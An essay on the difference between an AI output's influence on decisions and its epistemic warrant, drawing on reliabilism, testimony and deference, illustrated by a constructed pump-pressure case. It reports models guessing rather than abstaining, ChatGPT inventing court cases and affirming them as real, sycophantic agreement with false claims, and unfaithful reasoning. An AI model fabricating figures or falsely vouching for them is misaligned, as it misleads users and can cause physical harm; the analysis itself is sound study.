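# When AI Outputs Steer Decisions: Influence, Epistemic Authority and Warrant

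## What is the difference between influencing a decision and being warranted?

People and software both act on text produced by large language models. A doctor may rely on a model's summary of a consultation, and a control program may change a setting based on a figure in a model's output. An output is warranted if there is good reason to believe it, which can't be determined from how much it influences a decision. An unsupported figure can determine a machine's settings for months, while a carefully checked one can have no effect because nobody reads it.

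### How an output reaches a later decision

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next in the text it has received. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that such a system separates more likely continuations from less likely ones but does not separate true from false. This is a fair description of the procedure, but the system can still be quite accurate, because where the training text is mostly right about a subject, the likely continuation is mostly right too.

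A model's context is the text it receives at a given moment, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages and any documents or data the software has added. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function the surrounding software can run, such as a database query or a command to a machine. The model writes a request, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there.

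Contexts have a limited size, and most of what they hold disappears when a session ends. Many agents therefore write notes to a store outside the context and read them back later. *The Memory Trap* (2026) defines agent memory as information that passes from one session to another, whether as a raw record of the interaction or as notes that the agent wrote itself. A survey, *From Storage to Experience* (2026), puts one step of such an agent into a formula:

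$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

The agent samples its action $a_t$ from the probabilities that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the possible actions given the fixed instructions $I$, the current observation $o_t$ and the memory $m_t$ that the software has retrieved. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds an update function that rewrites the memory store after each step, using the old store, the new input, the action and any feedback. Outputs therefore feed into later outputs through memory, and one bad entry can affect many later steps. Neither formula contains a term for how well the evidence supports a remembered item. The loop runs without such a check, though a designer can add one to retrieval or to the update.

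In a constructed example of this loop, an operator at a small waterworks asks an AI assistant for the highest safe pressure of a transfer pump. The assistant does not have the manual in its context and does not run a search. It answers "8 bar", a plausible figure for a pump of that size, and saves a note that reads "Transfer pump, maximum safe pressure: 8 bar." Three weeks later, a second agent has to set the relief valve on the same line. It retrieves the note and sets the valve to release pressure at 8 bar. The pump is actually rated for 6 bar, so it is unprotected between 6 and 8 bar.

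### Influence, warrant, authority and authorization

Operational influence is the causal effect that an output has on a later belief, decision or action. We can test for it by running the valve agent again with the note deleted and seeing whether the setting changes. If the agent would have chosen 8 bar anyway, because that is the valve's factory setting, the note had no influence, even though the log records that the agent retrieved it. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) makes a similar comparison over 231 long tasks, between agents with conflicting memory and a baseline without memory. Moving the same memory text from the agent's standing instructions to its observations, alongside the page it was working on, did not remove the damage. On that benchmark, at least, remembered text could steer the agent without being presented as an instruction.

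An output can also influence what a system proposes without determining what it does. *Never the Number* (2026) makes this a design rule, in which a component that can fabricate information may affect which action a system proposes but never which action it executes. Under this rule, the agent at the waterworks might suggest a setting, but the valve controller would accept figures only from the plant's equipment register.

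Epistemic warrant is what makes a claim fit to be believed or relied on: evidence, sound inference, a reliable source. It comes in degrees. In Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, it has a compact definition:

$$\text{warrant}(P) = \langle O, I \rangle$$

Here $O$ stands for the observations that ground a proposition $P$, and $I$ for the admissible rules of inference that lead from them to $P$. Suppose the assistant had found the manufacturer's data sheet. The observations would be the printed rating and the serial number on the pump, and the rule would be that a sheet covering that serial number applies to that pump. Warrant grows when someone adds an observation, such as a pressure test, or a validated rule. The ordering is only partial because it works by inclusion, so two claims that rest on quite different evidence may have no ranking.

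The same authors distinguish a causal transition, which changes the state of a system, from an epistemic one, which increases the warrant of a proposition. Saving the pump note was only a causal transition because it changed the store without changing the evidence about the pump.

Their account is strict and counts neither confidence nor a well-made argument as support. Other theories of warrant would give some credit to a model whose unaided figures are usually right. We can avoid that dispute in the pump case by assuming that the assistant's unaided figures for this kind of equipment are wrong as often as they are right, so its record does not support the 8 bar figure.

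Epistemic authority belongs to a source rather than to a claim. A source has it when its superior position on a subject gives others reason to defer to it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) uses the philosopher Jäger's definition, in which a source is an authority for a particular person, in a particular domain and for a particular goal of inquiry. The person must correctly believe that the source is able and prepared to help with that goal, and the source must be able to help because it is in a substantially better epistemic position than the person. The manufacturer's engineer may therefore be an authority for the operator but not for the colleague who designed the pump with her.

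Philosophers disagree about how much of this a source needs. Subjectivist accounts require that the person see the source as superior, while objectivist accounts look to the source's actual position. Some objectivist accounts also require that the source have beliefs and be able to give reasons, which would exclude most or all software. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) attributes to Hauswald a functional view on which an AI system can qualify, because the gap in knowledge and the habit of deference resemble those between people and human authorities. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the familiar example of a pocket calculator, to which people rightly defer because they understand well enough what it can and cannot do. The assistant at the waterworks meets no such test, because the operator could walk over and read the plate on the pump, which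 puts her in the better position.

Authorization is permission to use a piece of content for a given action. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a set of permitted uses that depends on where a claim came from and who endorsed it. In the paper's example, a calendar tool can show that an hour is free, but this doesn't authorize the conclusion that the user wants to book it. If the waterworks had a rule that only a figure signed by the duty engineer may be used to set a relief valve, the rating on the data sheet would be warranted but unauthorized until she signed it.

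Influence, warrant, authority and permission can each occur without the other three. The guess in the original story had only influence, if the plant requires sign-off and nobody signed. An apprentice who runs a proper pressure test and writes the result in a notebook that nobody reads has produced a warranted figure, but he is not an authority for the duty engineer, his figure changes nothing and no one has approved its use. The manufacturer's engineer is an authority on the pump even if nobody calls her. If the duty engineer signs off the assistant's figure of 8 bar without checking the plate, and the plant then cancels the valve job, the figure has only permission.

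Influence and warrant are the pair that matters most for what follows, and the constructed case yields all four combinations of them.

| | Warranted | Not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| **Influential** | The assistant matches the serial number to the data sheet and saves "6 bar"; the later agent sets the valve by the note. | The assistant guesses and saves "8 bar"; the later agent sets the valve by the note. |
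| **Not influential** | The assistant saves "6 bar" from the data sheet under the pump's old name; the later search misses it, and the valve keeps its previous setting. | The assistant guesses and saves "8 bar"; the operator deletes the note before any agent retrieves it. |

An engineer who had only the valve log could not tell the two influential cases apart. In both, the log would show a search, a note containing a figure, and a successful command. The second agent could not tell them apart either, because the notes have the same form and neither includes a source. Failing to find the warranted note also matters, because the pump may stay unprotected even though the right figure is in the store. A note can influence the decision only if it is retrieved, and the note retrieved may not be the best supported. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how a summary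 from months ago can override fresh evidence simply because it retrieves more strongly.

### Two uses of the word "authority"

Technical papers use "authority" in two senses that philosophers have long distinguished, often without saying which they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that a theoretical authority gives others a reason to believe something, as a doctor does with a diagnosis, while a practical authority issues directives that are reasons to act. Research on how people respond to AI systems is mostly about belief, while research on agent memory is often about action, and more exactly permission. Ding and colleagues use "authority" to mean whatever permits a stored item to influence an action, and Zhan and colleagues use it to mean the uses that a source allows. The latter group's term "authority collapse" is therefore about permission,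 and describes a memory that keeps a claim but loses the limits its source placed on the claim's use.

In the benchmark that Zhan and colleagues built, a direct statement by the user carries the most permission and evidence from a tool carries the least. This order is sensible for permission, since only the user can decide what the user wants, but it would be absurd as a ranking of evidence, because the operator's recollection of the pump's rating would outrank a reading from a pressure sensor. Zhan and colleagues describe their labels as the product of a deployment policy, not as an intrinsic ranking of sources. To avoid confusing the two, it is safest to keep "authority" for the standing of a source and to call permission "authorization".

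### The guess that happens to be right

If the pump in the example were rated at 8 bar after all and everything else stayed the same, the valve setting would be correct and the pump would be safe. The assistant's figure would still have no more support than before, because the assistant had no manual and did no search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives a simpler case, in which William flips a coin and believes, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, but he still did not know that it would. The practical problem for the waterworks is the next pump. If its rating is 6 bar and the assistant again offers the typical figure, the earlier success will have taught the staff to trust a method that doesn't check the pump's rating.

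A warranted belief can also be false. A data sheet with a misprint gives the operator good reason to believe a false figure. In *Stored Is Not Supported*, He and Yu (2026) study what an agent may claim about itself and its user. In their model, support under a given policy does not imply that a claim is true, and lack of support does not imply that it is false.

A less obvious case arises when the evidence is available but the model doesn't use it. Suppose the manual was in the assistant's context and gave 8 bar, but the model would have answered "8 bar" whatever the manual contained. The assistant then has what epistemologists call propositional justification, which means having sufficient reason for a claim. It lacks doxastic justification, which means holding the claim in an appropriate way, typically on the basis of that reason. The operator couldn't tell this from the answer alone.

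A belief can be true by luck even when it rests on good evidence, properly used. This is Gettier's problem. A traditional analysis held that knowledge is justified true belief. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) imagined that Smith has applied for a job. The company's president has assured him that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket without knowing it. His belief is true and justified, yet it is not knowledge. The same problem arises with the pump if the assistant reads 8 bar off the plate, but the factory fitted another model's plate by mistake and the two models happen to share a rating. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the traditional analysis, but according to the Internet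 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, there is no consensus that any of them succeeds. Some philosophers reserve the word "warrant" for whatever turns true belief into knowledge. The misplaced plate supplies no warrant in that sense, though in the graded sense it supplies a fair amount, and certainly more than a guess would.

### Why this is a different failure from hallucination

People usually call a model's unsupported statements hallucinations, but the usual definition requires a statement to be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the word for plausible but incorrect statements, and compare the models that produce them to students facing a hard exam. They argue that most evaluations penalize admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses when unsure scores better than one that abstains. This credibly explains how a model produces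 a figure like 8 bar. But by their definition, the figure is a hallucination if the pump is rated at 6 bar and not if it is rated at 8, even though the assistant did the same thing and the second agent received the same note in both cases.

Romanchuk and Bondar make the same distinction. A hallucination is false content, but they are concerned with content that receives a standing it has not earned, whether or not it is correct. They call it semantic laundering when a claim gains that standing by passing through a trusted interface. They also describe it as a built-in form of Gettier's problem, but the comparison is loose because Gettier's characters hold true beliefs for good reasons, while a laundered claim may be false and may never have had reasons behind it.

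Lowering the rate of hallucination will prevent some wrong valve settings, but the remaining notes will still mix guesses with readings from data sheets, and the agent that retrieves them will still be unable to tell which are which. If the assistant had instead saved "8 bar, a guess, no document consulted", the figure would have been just as likely to be false, but the second agent would have had a reason to check the plate before touching the valve.

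## What could give an AI system's output warrant?

Unlike Romanchuk and Bondar, many philosophers would count a language model's reliability in its output's favor, because they think the way a belief was formed can justify it even if nobody can state the reasons for it. Others look for a source whose purpose is to produce truths, a speaker who vouches for the claim, or an argument that the user can follow. Most of these accounts began as accounts of human belief, and some fit language models better than others.

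### A process that is usually right

Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism is the simplest of them. As Durán and Formanek (2018) put it in *Grounds for trust*, if a person's belief in *p* at time *t* results from *m*, and *m* is a reliable process, then that belief is justified. A process is reliable if it tends to produce a high proportion of true beliefs, so one success does little to show that a process is reliable. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine raises the chance that the next cup will be good, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

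The view is attractive for computers because it doesn't require the believer to understand the process. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Durán and Formanek take this to mean that the person cannot access and check every step in a finite time. Someone who knows the circuitry could do so for a program that prints "hello world", but nobody could do it for a large simulation or a language model with billions of parameters.

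Goldman's version also doesn't require the believer to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek find this too lax for science, where researchers spend much of their effort showing exactly that. Under their computational reliabilism nobody has to survey the computation, but anyone who calls a checking method reliable must give reasons for it. They name four sources of reliability:

- verification and validation, where verification checks that the program solves the intended mathematical model and validation compares its results with measurements;
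- robustness analysis, which looks for a result that structurally different models share;
- a history of successful and failed implementations;
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the view to machine learning. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) sorts his later indicators into technical robustness, scientific practice and the social processes by which communities come to accept a system. Social acceptance seems the weakest of these, since a community can accept a bad system.

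Verification can establish little about a language model's answers. An engineer can check that the network's code runs as specified, but nobody has written down equations for pump ratings that the model is supposed to solve. Robustness analysis is also hard. Durán and Formanek's example is a study in which Ajelli and colleagues compared two very different epidemic simulations, one of which represented Italy's population person by person. Language models differ less from one another because their developers train them on much of the same text, so two models may agree because they share a mistake. A history of use helps only while the developer leaves the model unchanged. Most of the case for a model therefore rests on validation, which means asking it questions with known answers and counting how many it gets right.

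### The reference-class problem

Suppose a system answers 1,000 test questions about pump ratings and gets 950 right. The figures below are invented.

| Type of pump | Questions | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| Rare | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The overall score is an average weighted by how often each type occurs in the test:

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.95$$

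An operator with a rare pump who relies on the overall score will expect about one error in twenty answers, but the system got almost one in three questions about rare pumps wrong. Rare pumps make up a tenth of the questions but account for 32 of the 50 errors. In a plant where half the pumps were rare, the same system would be right only 83 percent of the time.

Using the record for rare pumps is better, but it doesn't settle which class of answers to use. Suppose that 50 of the 100 rare pumps appear in an online catalogue, and that the system gets 45 of those right but only 23 of the others. An answer about a rare pump in the catalogue then belongs to three classes, with success rates of 95 percent overall, 68 percent for rare pumps and 90 percent for rare pumps in the catalogue. We could go on dividing until the class contained only this one answer, and its success rate would be either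 100 percent or zero. Smaller classes also give less precise estimates. With 100 cases, sampling error alone gives the 68 percent figure a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 59 to 77 percent.

Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and reliabilists have not agreed on an answer to it. A workable rule is to divide the cases wherever there is reason to expect different error rates, as long as the user can tell which group her case belongs to and each group has enough cases to estimate its error rate. Under that rule, the 95 percent score is not enough to determine how much warrant an answer about a rare pump has, so the operator needs evidence from cases more like hers.

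An AI system can be accurate on average and still go wrong easily in particular cases. In an abstract for UC Irvine's *Epistemology of AI Conference* (2026), Nikolaj Pedersen argues that many true beliefs based on AI are not knowledge because they are not safe, which roughly means that they could easily have been false. He points to image classifiers that can read a picture correctly but misread it after someone changes its pixels in ways people can't see. His evidence comes from image classifiers, and how far language models share the fault would need to be tested separately.

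### A system built to produce truths

A process can also be reliable by accident. Suppose a damaged file makes the assistant answer "6 bar" to every question about a pump's pressure rating, and the waterworks happens to own only pumps rated at 6 bar. The process never gives this plant a wrong rating, but most people would hesitate to say that its answers have warrant.

Alvin Plantinga's 1993 proper-function account explains the hesitation. On his view, a belief has warrant if the faculties that produced it are working properly in an environment sufficiently like the one they were designed for. The relevant part of their design plan must also aim at true beliefs and be a good plan, meaning that beliefs formed according to it in such an environment are very probably true. The damaged assistant isn't working properly, so its answers lack warrant. Evolution might supply a design plan without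 a designer, but Plantinga's standard examples are manufactured things such as radios, so the account should suit software well, at least if we allow it to apply to outputs as well as beliefs.

The function of a language model is less clear. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model to predict the next token in existing text, and accurately predicting a false sentence counts as a success. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) replies that functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because children played with it and the manufacturer then added colors and molds. Developers likewise take a text predictor and train it further to answer questions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) discusses a similar suggestion by the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière, that a model might gain a function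 tied to the state of the world when it is later trained to align its outputs with that state.

Whether a model's design plan aims at truth depends on what the later training rewards. If human raters prefer confident and agreeable answers, the plan aims partly at pleasing them. Reynolds (2026) predicts in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that feedback from human preferences will improve a model's conversation before its connection to the facts. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as code that must pass a test, comes closer to meeting Plantinga's requirement. The same model could therefore meet it for programming but not for pump ratings. Plantinga also requires the plan to be a good one, which means it must be reliable, so the reference-class problem returns.

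### The instrument reading

A nurse can learn a patient's temperature from a thermometer even though the thermometer has no beliefs. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, classes simulations as instruments too, and a language model might also be one. An instrument still has to be shown to be reliable. Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue that trust in a simulation should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theory, without which it risks becoming little more than speculation.

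Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It may come from a calibrated assay, whose logs and reference standards would expose an error, or from a text-only model that produces it because numbers like that are common in laboratory reports. Reynolds calls an output "answerable" if a discrepancy with the facts can cause it to be changed or withdrawn. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the assay's version is strongly answerable.

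A text-only model has an indirect connection to the facts. The people who wrote its training text measured things and corrected one another, and some of those corrections survive in what the model learned. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. It stops when training stops, so if the manufacturer lowers a pump's rating next month, the model's answer can't reflect the change. Live answerability requires a current route from the facts to the output, such as a search or a sensor. A model that writes code, runs it, reads the error message and revises the code has such a route for that task.

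On the instrument reading, anyone who wants to use a language model at the waterworks should validate it on pump ratings and use it only for those. Most people don't limit their use of language models this way. Unlike a thermometer, which measures one quantity, a chat assistant will answer questions about almost anything, and no single calibration could cover them all.

### Can a model testify?

Much of what people know comes from other people's words. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, imagines a stranger who mentions that she grew up in Spokane. The listener has no particular evidence about whether she is trustworthy. Philosophers called reductionists think he needs other support for believing her, such as past experience of strangers talking about their home towns. Anti-reductionists think he is presumptively justified in believing her.

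Tyler Burge, an anti-reductionist, divides warrant into justification, where the believer can cite reasons, and entitlement, where she need not be able to cite any, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains. According to *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013), his case for testimony uses two default entitlements, one to rely on one's own understanding of the words and one to rely on the rationality of their source. Experience can defeat either. A reader can normally rely on her understanding of "6 bar", whoever or whatever produced it. The rationality of the source is more doubtful, because fluent text used to be good evidence of a rational author, and a language model produces fluent text even when the content is a guess. Anyone who knows that language models' output sometimes includes made-up figures already has a reason to suspend this second default.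 Burge later extended his ideas to computer-aided proof, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes. A proof checker is a more favorable case than a language model, since each step it accepts must follow a rule that preserves truth.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a model can testify at all. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, and he presumes that present systems have no mental states and therefore no intentions. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) holds that only something that can be a cooperative speaker can make an assertion, but allows that AI systems may transmit knowledge in another way. Cappelen and Dever argue instead that chatbots have minds and perform full speech acts.

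Bell lists Jennifer Lackey as an exception to the usual requirement. On Lackey's account, it can be enough that the audience reasonably takes an act of communication to convey the information. She also describes a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately from good sources. The pupils depend on the reliability of what the teacher says, so they learn something she doesn't believe. If Lackey is right about the teacher, a model's lack of belief does not by itself prevent people from learning from it.

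Bell advises keeping the definition of testimony unchanged and reasoning about AI systems as if they were testifiers, just as scientists reason with a model they know to be inexact. This is reasonable if one keeps track of where the analogy fails. Miranda Fricker, drawing on Edward Craig, distinguishes informants, whom we engage with as speakers, from sources of information such as thermometers. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) criticizes people for treating AI systems as informants about facts but dismissing whatever they report about their own inner states.

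The origin of such reports weakens the complaint somewhat. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the standard denial of consciousness through the stages of training. The denial was almost absent from the pre-training text but frequent in the much smaller set of example dialogues used afterwards. Drawing on the epistemology of testimony, Šekrst counts a self-report as evidence only if its words refer to the state in question and that state helped to cause them. These conditions also matter for more ordinary self-reports. If the assistant at the waterworks adds "I checked the manual", the remark is evidence of a check only if a check had some part in producing it. The operator would do better to look for the search in the log than to rely on the remark.

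### An expert's words at second hand

In another of the UC Irvine abstracts, Edward Mark avoids the question of whether the model is a speaker by comparing it to a reporter. A newspaper can tell its readers what a geologist said without knowing any geology. On Mark's proposal, a model can generate indirect reports of what some speaker E would say in response to a prompt, and a user is justified in believing *p* on the basis of the output if four conditions hold:

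1. E is an epistemic authority in a domain to which *p* is relevant.
2. There is an utterance in which E asserts *p*.
3. The model reliably reports the content of that assertion.
4. The user justifiably believes that the model is a reliable reporter of E's assertion.

An assistant that reads "6 bar" from the manufacturer's data sheet can satisfy all of them. The guess of "8 bar" does not, because the manufacturer never gave that figure for this pump. The proposal is less clear about new questions. If the operator asks about pumping hot brine, which the data sheet doesn't mention, the answer may be exactly what the manufacturer's engineer would say, but she may never have said it. Many answers also blend the words of a large number of authors without naming any. The user then can't tell who E is, and it is hard to see how she could justifiably believe that the model reports E well. The proposal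 fits best where a system cites a particular document that the user can open.

### Reasons the user can inspect

A cited document gives the user a reason she can examine for herself without having to examine the machine. Yunlong Cao, also at the UC Irvine conference, argues that experts can in principle verify any computer algorithm by going through its steps, but Durán and Formanek's point about surveying concerns what people can do in practice. The operator has only an afternoon, and she can check the output using the data sheet and the serial number, without the network's parameters.

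Models can also write out an argument for an answer, but the argument may not describe how the model reached it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) cites experiments in which models produced valid-looking reasoning for conclusions that came from the prompt's framing. Even so, if the operator can follow the argument and check its premises, she has her own reason to accept the conclusion, however the model reached it. If she can't, the argument is just more output that she has to judge by the system's record.

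Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, considers this difference fundamental. On his account, a person has reflective knowledge only if she understands the basis on which a claim counts as true or, failing that, consistently assesses the reliability of its source. She also has a duty to apply these standards within her field of competence. He thinks models reliably transmit information whose basis people have already established, but have no reflective justification for it. He worries that people will stop trying to understand when correct answers are so easy to get, and that a society that outsources understanding in this way will produce less of it.

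The worry is plausible, and it doesn't depend on models being wrong. Hila's claim that only reflective justification produces knowledge is harder to accept. Many philosophers want to allow that small children and animals know things, although they can't reflect on their grounds, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* notes. Hila's claim that models transmit information reliably also needs a reference class, because it may hold for questions about the boiling point of water but not for questions about a rare pump.

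### Epistemia and the case against reliance

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc think that even a reliable model leaves out something essential. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they divide human judgment into seven stages and compare each with a step in a language model. People start from perception and a social situation, parse situations, draw on experience and learned concepts, have goals, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure and care about the consequences. A model starts from text and splits it into tokens, and they find only statistical processing at every stage. Noticing uncertainty matters most for warrant, because it lets a person withhold judgment. On their account, a model has no internal signal of uncertainty and produces "I'm not sure" the same way it produces any other likely phrase.

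They call the resulting condition Epistemia. Plausible language takes the place of evaluation, so the user feels she knows something without having judged it. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, because that diagnosis assumes a source that could in principle deserve trust. Better models won't eliminate Epistemia, since it "persists even when systems are factually accurate". Retrieval and tools are only partial remedies, and may make answers more persuasive while leaving it unclear who is responsible for them. They want evaluators to test whether a system abstains when it should and whether its conclusions track causes instead of surface associations.

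Some of this can be tested. If a model outputs "I'm not sure" mainly when it would have been wrong, the phrase is useful evidence, whatever produced it. The disagreement over the claim about accurate systems is about what knowledge requires. A reliabilist would say that a user who relies on a process with a good record on her kind of question has a justified belief, even though she did none of the work herself.

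Sarma reaches a similar conclusion from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a single number, and training then adjusts the first model to raise that number. Sarma argues that a system bound by norms must treat some limits as non-negotiable and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. In Sarma's view, a system trained to raise a single number can do neither. It will trade anything for a higher score, so in Sarma's illustration it gives up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101. It also cannot stop, because a forbidden output is just one with a low score. Training a model to refuse only changes the scores, and an outside filter controls the model without making it responsive to norms.

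Sarma concludes that these systems have "zero normative authority" and that their outputs are statistical hypotheses, so a person must independently verify any that have serious consequences. The leading example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. Sarma also warns that verification fails if employers impose quotas on it, because the people checking will start looking for the expected format instead of judging the content.

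Sarma infers too much about how a model behaves in use from how it was trained. A deployed model samples tokens from probabilities that training has shaped, rather than calculating a reward for each answer and choosing the highest. How readily it trades accuracy for approval has to be tested by experiment. Sarma does cite experiments in which models agreed with users' false statements, so the danger is real. But even if the argument about norms were sound, the conclusion about verification wouldn't follow. Sarma contrasts a witness, who has obligations, with a courtroom recording, which can only be accurate or inaccurate, but an accurate recording is still excellent evidence. A thermometer has no normative standing either, yet nurses rely on it without checking every reading against a second one, because someone has tested it for this use. For the rare pumps, where a third of the answers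 are wrong, a reliabilist would give the operator the same advice as Sarma.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, make a broader reply. They accept the warning about fluent text but object that it compares a human supported by instruments, colleagues and institutions with a model considered alone. They note that people often reason from mere correlations and misjudge their own confidence, and that much of human reliability comes from written records, replication and review. A telescope doesn't perceive and a statistical procedure doesn't understand its variables, but both contribute to knowledge within practices that control what goes in, expose the results to challenge and make someone responsible for their use. Cabitza and Colombo don't claim that every such practice succeeds, only that a component's lack of understanding can't settle the epistemic standing of the whole system.

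Reynolds likewise assesses what he calls an arrangement, meaning a model together with the records, tools, sensors and reviewers active for a given task. He includes only what can causally affect the output, since information that can't reach the output can't correct it. A manual in a locked cabinet therefore adds nothing to the assistant at the waterworks. If the valve controller accepted figures only from the equipment register, the assistant's guess of 8 bar would not reach the relief valve, even though the assistant would understand pumps no better.

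## When should a person defer to a system that is more reliable than they are?

Suppose the waterworks installs a second system, which uses vibration readings to give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a pump's bearing is failing. In tests on pumps like the plant's, the system was right 90 percent of the time, and the operator, who judges by sound and touch, was right 70 percent of the time. A reliabilist would say that this record gives the verdicts warrant, but the record doesn't settle what the operator should do with her own opinion when the system contradicts it. Some philosophers think she should set her opinion aside, while others think she should weigh the verdict together with everything else she knows.

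### Replacing one's own reasons

The first view comes from political philosophy. As McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, Joseph Raz held that a practical authority serves people by issuing directives that reflect and replace the reasons they already have. The normal way to show that someone has this authority is to show that people will comply better with their own reasons by following the directives than by working from the reasons directly. Raz calls a reason that replaces others preemptive. A driver who treats the law as an authority stops at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing this against her hurry or the price of a ticket.

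Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, applies the idea to belief. An authority's believing *p* gives me a reason to believe *p* that replaces my other reasons bearing on *p*. I still know those reasons, but they no longer count. I am justified in treating someone this way if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. In a second version of the condition, I must judge that the belief is more likely to survive my later reflection than one I work out myself.

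The authority needn't be a person. Zagzebski gives GPS systems as an example, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of her book *Epistemic Authority* notes that she even counts a strategy as an authority. McMyler objects that this uses the word too broadly. Someone who copies her neighbor's gardening methods may benefit, but she isn't obeying the neighbor, who has told her nothing. Zagzebski grants that trust between people adds something that a navigation system lacks. For the operator, this is mostly a dispute about the word "authority", since she wants to know how far to believe the verdict, not whether she owes it obedience.

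### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption concerns error rates, and Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, quotes it at length. Suppose I first make up my own mind and then give the authority's view some extra weight. My error rate falls to the authority's in the cases where I then side with it, but stays as high as before in the cases where I still overrule it. I reach the authority's level only by deferring every time. Raz adds the proviso that no other relevant information is available.

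Lackey also describes an experiment that Zagzebski uses to support her view. A green light flashes on 75 percent of trials and a red one on the rest, and the subject has to predict the next color. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75 percent of the time. People choose green on about 75 percent of trials, so they are right only 62.5 percent of the time if their choices are otherwise unrelated to the sequence (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

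The operator's figures bear Raz out. If her errors are independent of the system's, 100 questions divide on average as follows.

| | Operator right | Operator wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | 63 | 27 |
| **System wrong** | 7 | 3 |

They disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of those:

$$P(\text{system right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.3}{0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.27}{0.34} \approx 0.79$$

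The operator gets 90 answers right if she always sides with the system and 70 if she always trusts herself. Tossing a coin whenever they disagree would get her 80 on average, ten fewer than always siding with the system.

The errors may not be independent, since a noisy motor could mislead both the operator and the sensors. But the system will still be right alone 20 more times than she is, because the cases they both get right add equally to both scores. With these two success rates, the system will be right in at least 75 percent of their disagreements, however correlated the errors are.

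### Weighing the verdict with everything else

Lackey argues that the track record still doesn't support preemption, because the operator could always follow the system without letting its verdict replace her own reasons. She could weigh those reasons, find that the verdict outweighs them every time, and get the same number of right answers. Lackey also thinks that always following the authority isn't the best policy. A person would do better to make exceptions when she knows that the authority is wrong or when its claim is highly doubtful, which she can do only if her background knowledge still counts.

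Preemptionists make an exception for absurd claims. In Zagzebski's example, a physician tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and the patient may then stop regarding the physician as an authority. Lackey replies that the advice looks absurd only in light of what the patient already knows about pills, so the patient is still weighing evidence. She prefers to see experts as advisors. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and have to assess the whole body of evidence, and they are not told that an expert's word replaces the rest. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), she had concluded that we should never believe preemptively. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes more moderate critics, himself included, who think preemption can be appropriate when the layperson is clueless and the authority is known to be highly reliable.

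Both views favor the system's verdict, but they differ about how confident the operator should be. Zagzebski writes about belief as all or nothing. If we extend her view to degrees of confidence in the natural way, the operator discards her own opinion and is 90 percent confident whether or not she had agreed with the system. That figure is correct on average, but it is too low when the two agree, since they are then right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95 percent. It is too high when they disagree, since the system is then right in only 79 percent of cases. Jäger reports a general argument of this kind by Katherine Dormandy, that an authority's word together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the authority's word alone.

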